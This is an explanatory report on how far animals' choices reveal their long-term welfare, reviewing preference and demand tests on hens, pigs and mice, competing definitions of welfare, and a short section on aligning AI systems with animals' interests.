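# Animals' short-term preferences and their long-term welfare: what behaviour tells us about an animal's values

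## The problem: what an animal chooses and what is good for it

Animals often choose things that harm them later. A dog with constant access to food may eat until it is badly overweight, and a dog recovering from surgery may lick its stitches until the wound reopens. Owners, vets and animal welfare scientists have to decide whether such choices show what is good for the animal or only what attracts it at that moment. A few writers on artificial intelligence have recently faced the same question, because an AI system that respected animals' interests would first have to find out what those interests are.

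The same behaviour supports opposite conclusions about what is good for an animal. One observer sees a dog lick its stitches whenever it can and reasons that licking must ease something, so a plastic collar that keeps its mouth away from the wound denies it the thing it most wants that week. Another observer sees the same licking and reasons that the dog has no idea what its tongue is doing to the stitches, and that the collar serves its strong interest in a closed wound. They disagree about what the behaviour is evidence of, though neither has overlooked any of it. Observers can disagree in the same way about an overeating dog, with one seeing a full bowl as a kindness and a diet as a deprivation, and the other seeing the reverse. More watching may not help, since a dog that understood the consequences and accepted them could empty the bowl in just the same way as a dog that knew nothing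 of them.

In this report, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, as shown in behaviour under stated conditions. The definition deliberately leaves out reasons, pleasure and foresight. Welfare is how well an animal's life goes for the animal itself, so a cow's milk yield bears on her welfare only if it makes her own life better or worse.

The definition of welfare is contested. Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, a review of experiments on animals' choices, use two components. The first is the animal's subjective experience: reasonable freedom from prolonged or intense pain, discomfort and frustration, together with positive experiences such as comfort and contentment. (Such pleasant or unpleasant feelings are also called affective states.) The second is biological functioning, which includes freedom from disease, injury, malnutrition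 and other threats to health and survival. The two usually go together, but if licking soothes a dog while damaging its wound, the dog's experience improves for a time as its biological functioning gets worse.

### Asking the hens

The idea of consulting animals about their own welfare can be traced to a 1965 report on intensively housed farm animals by a British government committee under Professor Brambell. Among other things, the committee criticised "chicken wire", the thin hexagonal netting on the floor of many hen cages, because it thought the hen's foot was poorly adapted to grip it. It recommended a heavier rectangular mesh. In Hansard (1966), the record of the British Parliament, the agriculture minister explained that the proposed standards rested on the committee members' own judgement of what was in the animals' interests, that no scientific findings could yet support this judgement,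 and that the members themselves thought it might soon need revising. Partly for that reason, he declined to write detailed housing standards into law.

W. H. Thorpe, a student of animal behaviour who sat on the committee, suggested in an appendix that one might "ask" the animals. His example was a chance observation of some African buffalo that had been kept in pens on their way to a new home in Nairobi National Park. After their release, they kept coming back towards human buildings at nightfall and trying to get into the paddocks. One tried to walk through the French windows of the director's office. Because these buffalo had lived both in pens and free, Thorpe thought it legitimate to ask them which they preferred.

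Hughes and Black applied the idea in 1973, in what Fraser and Matthews describe as the first experiment to use a preference test to study farm animal welfare. In a preference test, the experimenter offers an animal two or more options and records which it chooses or where it spends its time. Hughes and Black kept hens in cages with two sections, each with a different floor. They compared various materials in pairs and recorded how long the birds spent on each. The hens had no strong likes or dislikes, but overall they slightly preferred the fine chicken wire that the committee had condemned.

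This result made an impression because a committee had guessed how a floor feels to hens, and the hens, who are better placed to judge, did not choose as the guess implied. But the result is modest, because a choice between two options shows which one an animal prefers without showing how much it cares, as Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*. Even a tie is ambiguous. They cite mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-shaped maze with one drink at the end of each arm, the same mice chose each arm about equally often and hardly drank at all. Presumably the maze was at fault, and the mice still cared which drink they got.

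An animal's preferences also depend on conditions, which is why the definition of preference mentions them. Fraser and Matthews report that pigs are keen on straw when foraging but nearly indifferent to it when using a feeder, and that they choose to lie on it in a cool room but avoid it in a warm one. A claim that pigs prefer straw therefore needs to state the conditions.

Another limit, which better apparatus would not remove, is that time spent on a floor reflects only how the hen finds that floor now. Suppose, though nothing in the experiment shows it, that thin wire slowly injured hens' feet over a year of laying. The hens would have gone on choosing it until the injury began to hurt. The committee would then have been right that the wire was bad for their feet, even though the hens were right that it was comfortable, and someone would still have to decide whether the hens' choice or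 the committee's judgement was the better guide to their welfare.

### From hens to machines

Soenke Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, applied the problem to AI. Value alignment means making sure that AI systems pursue goals that match the values of those they affect. Researchers had nearly always meant human values, and Ziesche argued for including those of other animals. He divides the task into value extraction (working out what a being values), value aggregation (combining the values of many beings, or conflicting values, into one guide for action) and the technical job of instilling the result in a machine. For extraction, he draws on animal welfare science, which records what animals approach and avoid and measures their health and stress, and he would give AI systems the raw data.

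He then notes that some behaviour may be pleasurable in the short run but unhealthy in the long run, and that such behaviour gives "deceptive indicators" of welfare. His examples are eating unhealthy food and licking or scratching wounds.

Ziesche's word "deceptive" describes the problem well, but it also assumes part of the answer, because an indicator can be deceptive only relative to what one takes it to indicate. Ziesche holds that long-term health is a fundamental element of welfare, and on that premise the licking is misleading. Someone who thought that an animal's welfare is simply the moment-by-moment satisfaction of its preferences would not call the licking deceptive, because the dog is getting what it wants.

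He also puts the problem in an odd place. He lists it under aggregation, between the conflict of humans with animals and the conflict of predators with prey, as he does in the slides for a talk of the same title (Ziesche, 2023). If the dog has a short-term value and a long-term one, weighing them is aggregation of a sort, inside a single animal, and Ziesche's remedy is indeed to let an AI system's estimate of the long-term value override the other. But the dog's behaviour shows only the short-term value, licking, so the system must find the long-term value before it can weigh the two, and finding it is extraction. A system that records only "this dog values licking its wound" has made its mistake at that stage, before it combines any values.

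Some AI work has since begun to consider animals. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* reports that the constitution guiding Anthropic's Claude models mentions animal welfare, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training language models to associate the idea of a helpful assistant with compassion towards animals. But compassion alone does not settle what to do when an animal's choice conflicts with its welfare. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, a post from the advocacy group Anima International, concedes that even if someone could write an exact list of beliefs about animal welfare into AI systems today, it is not clear what the list should include.

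The most useful map of the options comes from work on human beings. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things with which an AI system might align:

1. Instructions: the system does what a person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person means it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer.
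4. Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
5. Interests, or well-being: it does what is best for the person, objectively speaking.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

A dog can hardly instruct a machine or explain what it meant, so instructions and intentions are of little use here. Values include everyone else's claims, so they go beyond what is good for this dog. That leaves revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests, which differ in the case of the licking dog.

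Suppose a device can lock or release the dog's collar. If it is designed to satisfy the dog's revealed preferences, it releases the collar, because the dog tries to lick its stitches whenever it can. A device designed to serve the dog's interests would keep the collar locked while licking endangers the wound, perhaps with some allowance for how miserable the collar makes the dog, since comfort is an interest too.

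Informed preferences are harder to apply. Most people would guess that the dog would leave the wound alone if it understood that ten minutes of licking might lead to a second operation. A device guided by informed preferences would then lock the collar, as would one guided by the dog's interests. But if the wound were a shallow graze that licking would keep open a day longer, a dog that understood this might accept the extra day for the relief. A device guided by informed preferences would let it lick, while one guided by an interest in quick healing would not. Gabriel, following David Hume, warns that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including self-harm. A perfectly informed dog that cared only about the next minute would therefore keep licking.

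### Three gaps between choice and good

People too can prefer things that harm them, and Gabriel names several causes. They may not know of the harm, they may be addicted, they may discount the future very steeply (giving a harm much less weight because it comes later), or they may want to hurt themselves. These causes are quite different, but the resulting choices can look the same to an observer. With animals, at least three ways in which a choice can differ from what is good for the animal are worth separating.

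An animal can feel driven to get something and take little pleasure in it once it has it. The usual names for the two are wanting and liking, and human addiction is a familiar example of the gap between them. A choice can therefore serve an animal badly even in the short term, as it would if a dog licked its paw compulsively and got no relief. A preference test records only the choice. Inferring feeling from it requires an assumption, which Fraser and Matthews acknowledge by writing that an animal's preferences are "presumably" closely linked to its experience at the time of the choice.

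An animal can enjoy what it chooses and still be worse off later. Duncan, an early critic of preference tests whom Fraser and Matthews quote, wrote in 1978 that animals "cannot be expected to weigh up the long-term consequences of their decisions". He was thinking of hens with trap-nests, boxes that a hen can enter to lay but cannot leave until a handler lets her out. She may sit there for hours after laying, without food, water or company. Hens keep using the nests, but a hen that walks in may be acting only on her urge to lay. Her choice therefore does not show that she is indifferent to the confinement, or that a good nest outweighs it for her. Experiments can test Duncan's general claim about animals, but his point about how to interpret the hen's choice does not depend on that claim.

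The remaining gap is between what is good for an animal and what helps it reproduce. Ziesche quotes the writer Brian Tomasik: "evolution optimizes for reproductive success rather than individual wellbeing". Fraser and Matthews expect a wild animal in surroundings like those its species evolved in to have preferences that promote the health and survival of "the individual and its offspring". Because those preferences also serve the offspring, an animal that wears itself out feeding its young may be choosing exactly as natural selection shaped it to choose, with full enjoyment and even full foresight, and still be harming itself.

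This differs from evolutionary mismatch, in which a tendency that helped an animal's ancestors harms it in its present surroundings. Fraser and Matthews describe a related case in polluted water, where the protective tendency is missing. Many fish swim away from copper, but fish generally don't avoid phenol or selenium, even at levels that seriously injure or kill them, presumably because they never evolved the ability to detect these substances. This behaviour is bad for the fish's offspring as well as for the fish.

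The overeating dog could be an example of any of these gaps, or of several at once. It may eat so fast that it barely tastes the food. It may enjoy every mouthful but have sore joints years later as a result. It may have inherited an appetite that suited ancestors that ate irregularly and bred young. Evidence on one of these points doesn't settle the others. For example, we could prove that the dog enjoys its food without learning whether overeating will harm its joints.

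How much weight each gap deserves depends on how welfare is defined, and there are four main views. The first is that what an animal consistently chooses in a fair test is the best guide to its good. Nicol (2023) comes close to this view in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture* when she suggests that a hen's preference can serve as a "gold standard" in welfare assessment. The second is that a choice is good for the animal to the extent that it leaves the animal sound, growing normally and free from disease and injury. The third is that a choice should be judged by the balance of pleasant and unpleasant states across the animal's life, counting both the relief of licking and the later pain of an open wound. The fourth is that what is good for an animal is what it would want if it understood what its choice would bring.

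## Going by what the animal chooses

Someone who goes by choice trusts the hens over the committee about thin wire. This requires only that a hen standing on a floor knows better than a committee what the floor is like for her.

A floor may be cold, press on a hen's feet, give way when she walks or offer her something to scratch at. A scientist could measure each of these without knowing how much it matters to her, but her choice presumably reflects all of them together. In *Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens*, Nicol, Caplen and colleagues (2009) describe the assumption behind relying on such choices, which is that even domestic animals in artificial surroundings can combine all the relevant inputs and choose in their own best interests.

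Letting animals choose also guards against human projection. Franks (2019) points out in *What do animals want?* that people rely mainly on vision while many other species rely on smell or hearing, so human intuitions about a good life for them may be badly wrong. Judging an animal's housing by the same intuition used to design it is circular. An experiment on sheep shows how an animal's choices can provide independent evidence. Some vets had claimed that immobilising sheep with a low-voltage current through the body makes restraint for shearing less distressing. In work described by Fraser and Matthews, Rushen trained sheep to move along a runway to a pen and restrained them there, some with the current and some without. Over repeated trials, the sheep that received the current became harder to move along the runway than the others. They evidently disliked what happened at the end of it,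 even though an immobilised sheep may look calm to a person.

The other main argument comes from evolution. Marian Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist who did much of the early work on hens' preferences, argues that suffering evolved to help animals avoid danger and other threats to fitness (their success in surviving and reproducing). Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, therefore treats an animal's efforts to reach or escape a situation as evidence of how it feels there. Ancestors that liked what injured them left fewer descendants, so animals today should mostly want what is good for them. *Food preferences in farm animals* offers some support, reporting that farm animals can often balance their diet when offered two unbalanced foods. Fitness and welfare differ, but starvation and injury usually harm both.

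Choice tests would be of no use if animals chose at random. Nicol reports an experiment in which she and her colleagues repeatedly offered hens pairs of pens that differed in their provision for foraging, perching and nesting. The hens disagreed about which pen was best, but each hen tended to pick the same one at least five times out of six, and the most consistent hens also chose fastest. Their choices were also transitive more often than expected by chance, so a hen that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C. This suggests that each hen was comparing the pens on a stable scale. It doesn't show that the scale measures her welfare, because an animal can consistently choose something harmful, as a dog does when it licks its stitches at every opportunity.

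### How much an animal wants something

A simple choice doesn't show how strongly an animal prefers something. One remedy is to make the animal give up one thing it wants for another. Hens prefer large cages to small ones and litter (loose material such as wood shavings) to wire. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, set these two preferences against each other, and her hens entered cages so small they could hardly turn round in them to get litter. The floor mattered more to them than the space, which an observer would not have guessed from watching them only in large cages.

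That result shows which of two things the animal wants more, but not how strongly it wants either. Dawkins used hunger as a scale to measure this strength. In an experiment that Fraser and Matthews describe, she trained hens to enter two cages from a common starting point. One cage had litter, in which a hen could dustbathe (work loose material through her feathers), but no food. The other had food but no litter. Dawkins then made the hens choose after zero, 3 or 12 hours without food. Food should attract a hen more strongly the longer she has gone without it, so the strength of her wish for litter can be measured by how many hours without food it takes for the two to attract her about equally. Under the conditions of the experiment, the hens' motivation to dustbathe was about as strong as their motivation to eat after 3 hours without food.

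Dawkins also borrowed the idea of demand from economics. In a demand test, the experimenter makes a resource harder to get, usually by requiring more work, and records how much of it the animal still takes. Demand is inelastic if the amount hardly falls, as tends to happen with things that people call necessities, and elastic if it falls a lot, as tends to happen with luxuries.

Matthews and Ladewig, whose study Fraser and Matthews summarise, made pigs press a plate with their noses to earn either food or contact with another pig. As the number of presses required for each food reward rose from 1 to 30, the pigs pressed more, and so got a fairly constant amount of food. When the reward was company, they did not press enough to make up for the increase, and they got less of it. Their demand for food was therefore less elastic than their demand for company.

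Elasticity is the percentage change in the amount taken divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose a pig earns 20 rewards when each takes one press. If the price rises to 10 presses and the pig still earns 20 rewards, it is pressing 200 times, and the elasticity is zero. If it earns only two, it is pressing 20 times, as before, and its rewards have fallen by the same factor as the price has risen. Researchers plot demand on logarithmic axes so that equal distances stand for equal proportional changes. On such a graph, the pig's demand has fallen along a line with a slope of −1. Economists call demand elastic when the slope is steeper than that.

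Dawkins concluded from this that withholding something for which an animal shows inelastic demand is likely to make it suffer. But an animal may also suffer without something for which its demand is elastic. A person who visits friends less often when train fares go up may still be lonely, and the pigs may have missed company that they would not press 30 times to get.

How hard an animal will work for something also depends on what else it can have. Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, gave 12 mice access to plain water in one corner of a cage and raised the number of nosepokes required by one each day. In the next corner, a single nosepoke always gave access to bitter quinine solution. After 64 days, when the researchers stopped the test, ten of the mice were still making 64 nosepokes for ten seconds at the water. Since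 the mice could have drunk the quinine solution at any time, the test measured how much they disliked quinine rather than how much they needed water.

Low demand is harder to interpret, because an animal may want something but be unable to work for it. LayWel, a project on the welfare of laying hens, reported that hens readily chose litter when it was freely available but were "unwilling or unable" to work for it in some experiments. Fraser and Matthews give the example of an experiment in which hens had to peck a key to enlarge their cage. Hens naturally peck for food but walk to reach new places, so a hen might fail to peck for more space because she never connected the two.

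High demand leaves open what sort of want lies behind it. If a hen's wish to dustbathe builds up like hunger, she should work harder to dustbathe after being kept from it. Widowski and Duncan (2000), in *Working for a dustbath*, tested this by adding weights to a door that hens had to push open to reach peat moss. Most hens would work to reach peat they could see, but those that had gone without dustbathing were not necessarily willing to push harder than those that had just dustbathed. Perhaps the hens were seeking pleasure, as the paper's subtitle suggests, rather than relieving a growing discomfort. Wing-flapping seems to be different. Nicol found that hens released after a month or two in close confinement flapped and stretched far more than usual, as if the urge had been growing. Both findings are reasons to give hens what they want, but keeping a hen from flapping may leave her increasingly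 frustrated, while keeping her from dustbathing may mainly deprive her of a pleasure.

Demand tests also cannot easily show how much an animal values having any choice at all because, as Franks observes, any animal in such a test is already learning, exploring and choosing what to work for. Nor is effort always a drawback to the animal, since animals of many species will work for food they could get without working.

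### Whether choice agrees with other signs of welfare

If choice is a good guide to welfare, animals should show fewer signs of stress and ill health in the surroundings they choose. Nicol, Caplen and colleagues tested this. Over 40 weeks they housed 60 hens in three environments in turn, took more than 100 measurements of each hen in each comparison, and recorded which environments she chose. Because hens differed in their preferences, the researchers compared each hen's measurements between pairs of environments and looked for differences associated with her choices, rather than for the healthiest environment overall.

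Several measures of welfare were linked to hens' choices. In the environments they chose, hens had a lower body temperature, less glucose in their blood and a lower ratio of heterophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell whose ratio scientists use as a sign of stress. They also reacted less to new things, digested their feed better and groomed themselves more. But many other measures that scientists had considered valid signs of welfare were not linked to choice.

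How we interpret those missing links depends on how far we already trust choice as a guide to welfare. Nicol and her colleagues used choice as the reference point, so they treated measures that did not correlate with it as doubtful measures of welfare. Someone who defines welfare by health could conclude instead that the hens were not taking that part of their welfare into account. We cannot tell from the statistics which interpretation is right, but a sore on a hen's foot would be bad for her even if hens never considered sores when choosing a floor.

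In a later experiment, the same research group no longer assumed that any one measure was the true one. Paul, Browne and colleagues, in *Assessing animal welfare*, moved 60 hens from identical pens into two kinds of housing. Half went to pens that, judging by earlier studies, most hens would prefer, with deep wood shavings, a dustbath, high perches and treats such as sweetcorn and cheese. The other half went to pens about half as long, with wire floors, a low perch, four hours of white noise a day and mild frights such as recorded barking. The researchers took measurements after about 6 and 24 weeks. At the end, they let each hen choose seven times between a pen like her own and a pen like the one she had started in, to find out whether she herself preferred her housing.

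The researchers gave 24 of the hens a test of judgement bias, which is meant to reveal an animal's mood. Each hen learned to peck an orange circle of one shade to get a mealworm, and to leave another shade alone because pecking it brought a puff of air. The researchers then showed her shades in between. A hen that pecks at these behaves as if she expects the mealworm, and researchers take this "optimism" as a sign that she feels well.

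| Measure | Hens in generally preferred pens, compared with the rest | Hens that preferred their own pen, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching and pecking at the ground | More at 6 and 24 weeks | More at 6 weeks only |
| Water in droppings (rises with stress) | Less at 6 and 24 weeks | No difference |
| Blood glucose | No difference | Lower at 6 weeks only |
| Corticosterone (a stress hormone) and white-cell ratio | No difference | No difference |
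| Pulse during handling (taken only at the end) | Lower | Lower |
| Pecking at in-between shades overall | No difference | More at 6 weeks only; not significant after correction |

The agreement is only partial, and some of it is weak evidence of lower stress. Hens in the better pens had shorter claws at both dates, probably because they had litter to scratch in. They were also a little heavier, which may be because they had been eating cheese. Their drier droppings and slower pulse are better evidence that they were under less stress, and the droppings matched the group's earlier findings. However, the white-cell ratio, which had been associated with choice in 2009, did not differ between the pens this time. Paul and colleagues suggest that their worse pens may not have been bad enough to produce a difference, since the bare pens in the earlier work had lacked even a perch or a nest box.

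The result for optimism is weak. At 6 weeks, hens that preferred their own housing pecked at more of the in-between shades, but the difference was only just significant (P = 0.048). With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, and the link disappeared once the researchers corrected for this. By 24 weeks there was no significant difference even without the correction. The researchers suggest that the hens may have got used to their housing, as people often do after good or bad fortune. But they tested the hens' preferences only at the end, months after the 6-week measurements, and these preferences may have changed in between.

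About a quarter of the hens in the worse pens chose a pen like their own over the more comfortable one they had started in. Perhaps it suited them, or perhaps they had grown used to it. Franks describes why such choices are hard for a keeper to go by. An unusual preference may be a harmless individual difference, which the keeper should accommodate, or a sign that the animal is coping badly, in which case the keeper should try to change it.

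Together, the two studies support moderate trust in hens' choices of housing, but they do not test the kind of choice that makes the licking dog puzzling. The hens had lived for weeks in the pens they were choosing between, and nobody had designed a pen to be attractive at first but harmful after a few months.

### Choices beyond an animal's capacities

Fraser and Matthews argue that preferences protect an animal only within its sensory, cognitive and affective capacities. The fish that fail to avoid phenol show a sensory limit. Rats show a cognitive one, because they quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food with a distinctive flavour, but not one that differs only in colour or pellet size. They can presumably see the difference, but they don't readily connect how a food looks with feeling ill afterwards. A dog that licks an itching wound may have a similar limit if it can feel both the itch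 and the later pain but cannot connect the pain with its licking.

Some things that are good for animals, such as future health, are also hard to offer them as a choice. Franks remarks that it is easier to ask a zebrafish whether it wants to eat bloodworms than whether it wants to be healthy. Franks also cites a study that found no evidence that pigs would work to reach a rubber mat, although earlier research had shown that such mats help keep pigs at a comfortable temperature. If a pig doesn't know what a mat will do for it, its indifference is weak evidence that mats don't affect its welfare.

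Fraser and Matthews recommend testing the kinds of choice that the species plausibly evolved the ability to make and that the individual is used to making. Choices between short-term and long-term benefits may not meet these conditions. They illustrate this with the legend of Saint Francis and the wolf of Gubbio. The wolf had been terrorising the town, and the saint offered it regular meals and a settled life inside the walls. It accepted and was happy for a while, but eventually fled in misery. Fraser and Matthews think the wolf probably could not weigh a free meal against the lasting constraints of town life.

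These conditions are sensible, and a hen choosing between two floors she has lived on meets them well. But applying them requires some of the outside judgement that relying on the animal's choice was supposed to replace. Someone must decide what the species evolved to do, what this animal is used to and whether the choice will harm it later. The dispute about the licking dog is mostly over that last question.

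Captivity makes the conditions harder to meet. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, gives evolutionary mismatch as one reason and adds that artificial selection may have eroded domestic animals' ability to choose well. For example, animals bred for fast growth might also inherit a larger appetite. Their hunger would then reflect the breeder's goals, and the evolutionary argument would give no reason to think that satisfying it was good for them.

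Captivity can also change what an animal wants during its own lifetime. Sometimes the animal is only unfamiliar with an option. In Dawkins's experiments, hens from battery cages at first tended to choose a cage over an outdoor run, but a few minutes in the run were enough to change this. More exposure solves that problem, but it is less clear what would have solved the problem in a case Franks describes. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers found that laboratory rats would work hard for opioid drugs. Later studies found that rats in more complex surroundings, with other rats for company, avoided the drugs. The earlier rats' choices were good evidence that they wanted opioids, but not that opioids had a place in a good life for a rat. The rats may have needed a better cage, which was not among the options. Choice tests show only how an animal ranks the options it is given, and its present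 condition affects that ranking.

### Nicol's reply

Bateson reports that Nicol replied in 1997 to the objections from captivity and artificial selection. Nicol argued that even if a choice is not adaptive in the long run, giving the animal what it wants may still be best for its welfare, as long as its physical health is not severely compromised.

This reply drops the claim that animals' wants reliably promote their fitness, which it does not need. A hen that dustbathes in a clean indoor pen may gain nothing in survival or offspring and still be better off for doing it. The reply still relies on the connection between getting what one wants and feeling well, and on the animal being better placed than anyone else to know what it wants.

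The proviso about health is a larger concession, because it lets choice decide only within limits set by health. An animal's choice does not reveal whether its health is in danger, so someone has to examine the animal, and their findings can overrule its choice. Dawkins relies on what animals want, but she also considers health separately. In *The science of animal suffering*, she bases improvements in welfare on two questions, the first of which is whether a change will improve the animal's health.

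Within those limits, it helps if the animal can keep choosing. *Environmental choices of farm animals* (1997) raises the possibility of giving farm animals facilities in which they can keep choosing for themselves, instead of using experiments to decide for them once and for all. A hen that can move between two floors doesn't have to foresee that the wire will hurt her feet, because she can leave it when the pain begins. This is an advantage over a single test, but it works only if the harm comes with some warning and the animal can still escape it. It doesn't protect a dog that stops licking its wound only after the wound has opened.

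The proviso also depends on what counts as "severely" compromising health. Presumably a reopened surgical wound would count and a graze that stays open for an extra day would not. Overeating is harder to classify. An owner who judged each meal separately would never find one that severely compromised the dog's health, and the dog would still become dangerously overweight. The owner has to judge the pattern of meals over several years, which the dog never chooses as a whole. The proviso also leaves out later suffering that involves no illness. A hen may spend hours frustrated in a trap-nest and come out healthy, and on a literal reading of Nicol's reply, that frustration would be no reason to keep her out.

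## Going by health, or by how the animal feels over time

Nicol puts an animal's health ahead of its choice only when the danger is severe. Other scientists give less weight to choice, treating it as evidence of either how well the animal is coping with its surroundings or how it feels. On both views, a choice's later effects can matter more than its immediate appeal.

These two accounts can also disagree with each other. Fraser, Weary and colleagues (1997), in *A scientific conception of animal welfare that reflects ethical concerns*, imagine two people who meet to walk their dogs. One dog gets regular veterinary care, two low-fat meals a day and walks on a leash. The other has burrs in its coat, gets generous meals at irregular times and has never worn a collar. Cars killed its owner's first two dogs. Each owner feels sorry for the other's dog.

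### Welfare as functioning

Donald Broom's *Indicators of poor welfare* (1986) defines an individual's welfare as "its state as regards its attempts to cope with its environment". On this definition, an animal's welfare is satisfactory if it copes easily, poor if it copes only by using a lot of time and energy, and obviously poor if it fails to cope.

Scientists can look for signs of failure, such as early death, disease, slow growth and fewer surviving offspring. They can also look for signs of strain, such as a raised heart rate, heavy use of the adrenal glands (which release stress hormones), repetitive movements and self-inflicted injury. Broom lists self-inflicted injury as a way of trying to cope. If a dog licks its paw raw, the wound is therefore evidence of poor welfare, and so is the struggle that the licking may reveal, though someone who judges welfare by an animal's choices would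 first see the licking as a preference.

An advantage of this approach is that scientists can measure most of these signs. A vet can weigh a dog or inspect its wound without first deciding what the dog's experience is like. Such measurements can also reveal slow harms that no single choice would. Broom cautions that a herd's average growth can be normal while some animals in it get too little food, so scientists must assess each animal's welfare. Broom also cautions that, since individuals cope in different ways, a good result on one measure, such as growth, doesn't rule out a problem.

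Health also affects nearly everything else an animal might want or enjoy. A lame hen can't reach the perch she prefers, and a dog with painful joints misses its walks as well as being in pain. So even someone who cares only about an animal's choices or feelings has a strong reason to protect its health.

On that argument, health matters for what it makes possible. Broom (1991), in *Animal welfare*, goes further, holding that welfare can be poor without suffering and should not be defined by subjective experience alone. Fraser and colleagues give the example of pigs, which show little avoidance of ammonia in the air at levels that damage their lungs and airways, and no clear discomfort until the damage is far advanced. On Broom's account, a pig's welfare declines as its lungs deteriorate, whereas someone who goes by feelings would say that it declines only once the pig feels worse. Both would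 ventilate the barn if the pig were going to live long enough to suffer, but they would disagree about a pig that was slaughtered before the damage began to hurt.

Judging welfare by health alone overlooks animals that are healthy but frustrated or afraid. A calf that drinks its milk from a bucket may be fully nourished and still have a strong urge to suck, which it directs at its neighbours. Fraser and colleagues also describe sows tethered in stalls that are well fed, free from disease and breeding efficiently, but that escape whenever they can and make sounds scientists associate with frustration. John McGlone, an American animal scientist, proposed in 1993 that welfare is poor only when disturbed physiology impairs survival or reproduction. By that standard, the sows are doing well, and so would be an animal that lived in terror without falling ill. Hardly anyone would accept this standard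 for a person, and it is hard to see why it should be more acceptable for a sow.

Broom avoids this result because he counts the strain of coping as well as the failure to cope, and he includes feelings among the things that help an animal cope. In a later review, *Can positive welfare counterbalance negative and can net welfare be assessed?* (Broom, 2023), he writes that what animals like and what they want are both important to them. Broom's definition is more plausible than McGlone's proposal but less decisive. If licking relieves a dog while damaging its wound, one part of its welfare improves and another gets worse, and the definition gives no way to weigh them.

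It is also unclear when a bodily change becomes a welfare problem. An animal in the cold first adjusts its blood flow, probably without noticing. It may then feel cold and look for warmth, and if the cold persists, its immune system may weaken. Someone who judges welfare by feelings can say it is affected once the animal feels cold, but someone who judges it by functioning has no such obvious point. Gary Moberg, a stress researcher, suggested looking for "pre-pathological states", such as weakened immunity, that predict real harm to health. Including these states makes judging by functioning better at dealing with delayed harm. An overweight dog may be free from disease for years, but if its weight predicts disease, its owner can conclude that overeating is bad for it before any symptoms appear.

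Could measures of health simply stand in for measures of feeling? If pain and hunger evolved to make animals protect themselves, an animal that functions well should usually feel well too. Fraser and colleagues explain why this often fails in captivity by comparing an animal's adaptations with the challenges it faces:

- Some adaptations no longer serve their original purpose. The calf's urge to suck is one, and it can leave the calf frustrated but well nourished.
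- For some challenges, the animal has no adaptation. The pig breathing ammonia may become ill without minding the air. Fraser and colleagues put obesity here too, because animals may be poorly equipped to avoid it when rich food is always available.
- For others, the animal has an adaptation that proves inadequate. A pig in severe cold may both feel cold and become ill.

Health and feelings go together reliably only in the last of these cases. The licking dog doesn't clearly fit any of them, because it can feel both the itch and the wound, but at different times.

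### Welfare as feeling

Ian Duncan holds that an animal's welfare consists entirely of what it feels. Fraser and colleagues report his argument that a plant can be healthy or diseased, but it makes little sense to speak of its welfare, because plants lack feeling. Duncan concludes that something affects an animal's welfare only if it affects how the animal feels.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because even if a being must be able to feel to have any welfare, other things, such as health, might also count once it can. Fraser and colleagues point out that some scientists and philosophers hold a view of this kind. Duncan also needs to claim that nothing harms an animal unless the animal feels it or its effects. Many people find that claim convincing about painless lung damage but less convincing about, say, a chimpanzee that grows up content but never develops its normal mental abilities.

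In philosophy, hedonism is the view that welfare consists only in pleasant and unpleasant experience. A hedonist can care a great deal about what animals choose, but only because choices are evidence of feelings. Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions*, recommend using choice tests in this way, alongside other measures of welfare. The sheep's resistance to going back to the electric current was evidence that the current felt bad. If better evidence had shown that it felt fine, a hedonist would have had no reason to respect their resistance.

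In its simplest form, the hedonist's calculation adds up every feeling over the period in question:

*W* = *v*₁*t*₁ + *v*₂*t*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*t*ₙ

Here *W* is the animal's welfare over the period, each *v* is the intensity of a feeling (positive if pleasant, negative if unpleasant) and each *t* is how long that feeling lasts. The formula doesn't include the date of a feeling, so an hour of pain next week counts as much as an hour of equal pain now. Ten minutes of relief from licking a wound is a gain, but a week of pain from reopening it may be a much larger loss. The same kind of sum determines whether a plastic collar that prevents licking would be worth the discomfort.

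The results can differ from those of a health check. Fraser and colleagues give the example of a habitual smoker, who gets pleasure and relief from distress by smoking. They see no solid grounds for assuming that later suffering will outweigh this, so smoking might improve a person's welfare while damaging their health. Duncan acknowledged that his definition produces such "anomalies". Similarly, an old dog with a few months to live may enjoy eating more than it should. If it will die before the extra weight causes it any discomfort, a hedonist has no objection on the dog's behalf to letting it overeat. That seems to me less anomalous than the smoker's case, and perhaps a point in hedonism's favour.

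An animal's feelings are hard to quantify in practice because researchers can time how long they last but have no comparable instrument for measuring their intensity. The Welfare Footprint framework, a method for comparing sources of animal suffering, therefore records how long animals spend at each of four levels of pain intensity. If one kind of housing causes less time in pain than another at every level, researchers can conclude that it is better in that respect without deciding how much worse one level is than the next.

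Often, though, the choice is between severe pain for a short time and mild pain for a long time. *Short agony or long ache* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, 2024) addresses this problem. Suppose treating a dog would cause two hours of severe pain and leaving it untreated would cause 100 hours of mild pain. If one hour of severe pain is as bad as *r* hours of mild pain, treatment is as bad as 2*r* hours of mild pain, so it is better for the dog than no treatment if *r* is below 50 and worse if *r* is above 50. Two vets could agree on how many hours of each kind of pain the dog would feel and still disagree about treatment because one put *r* at 20 and the other at 200.

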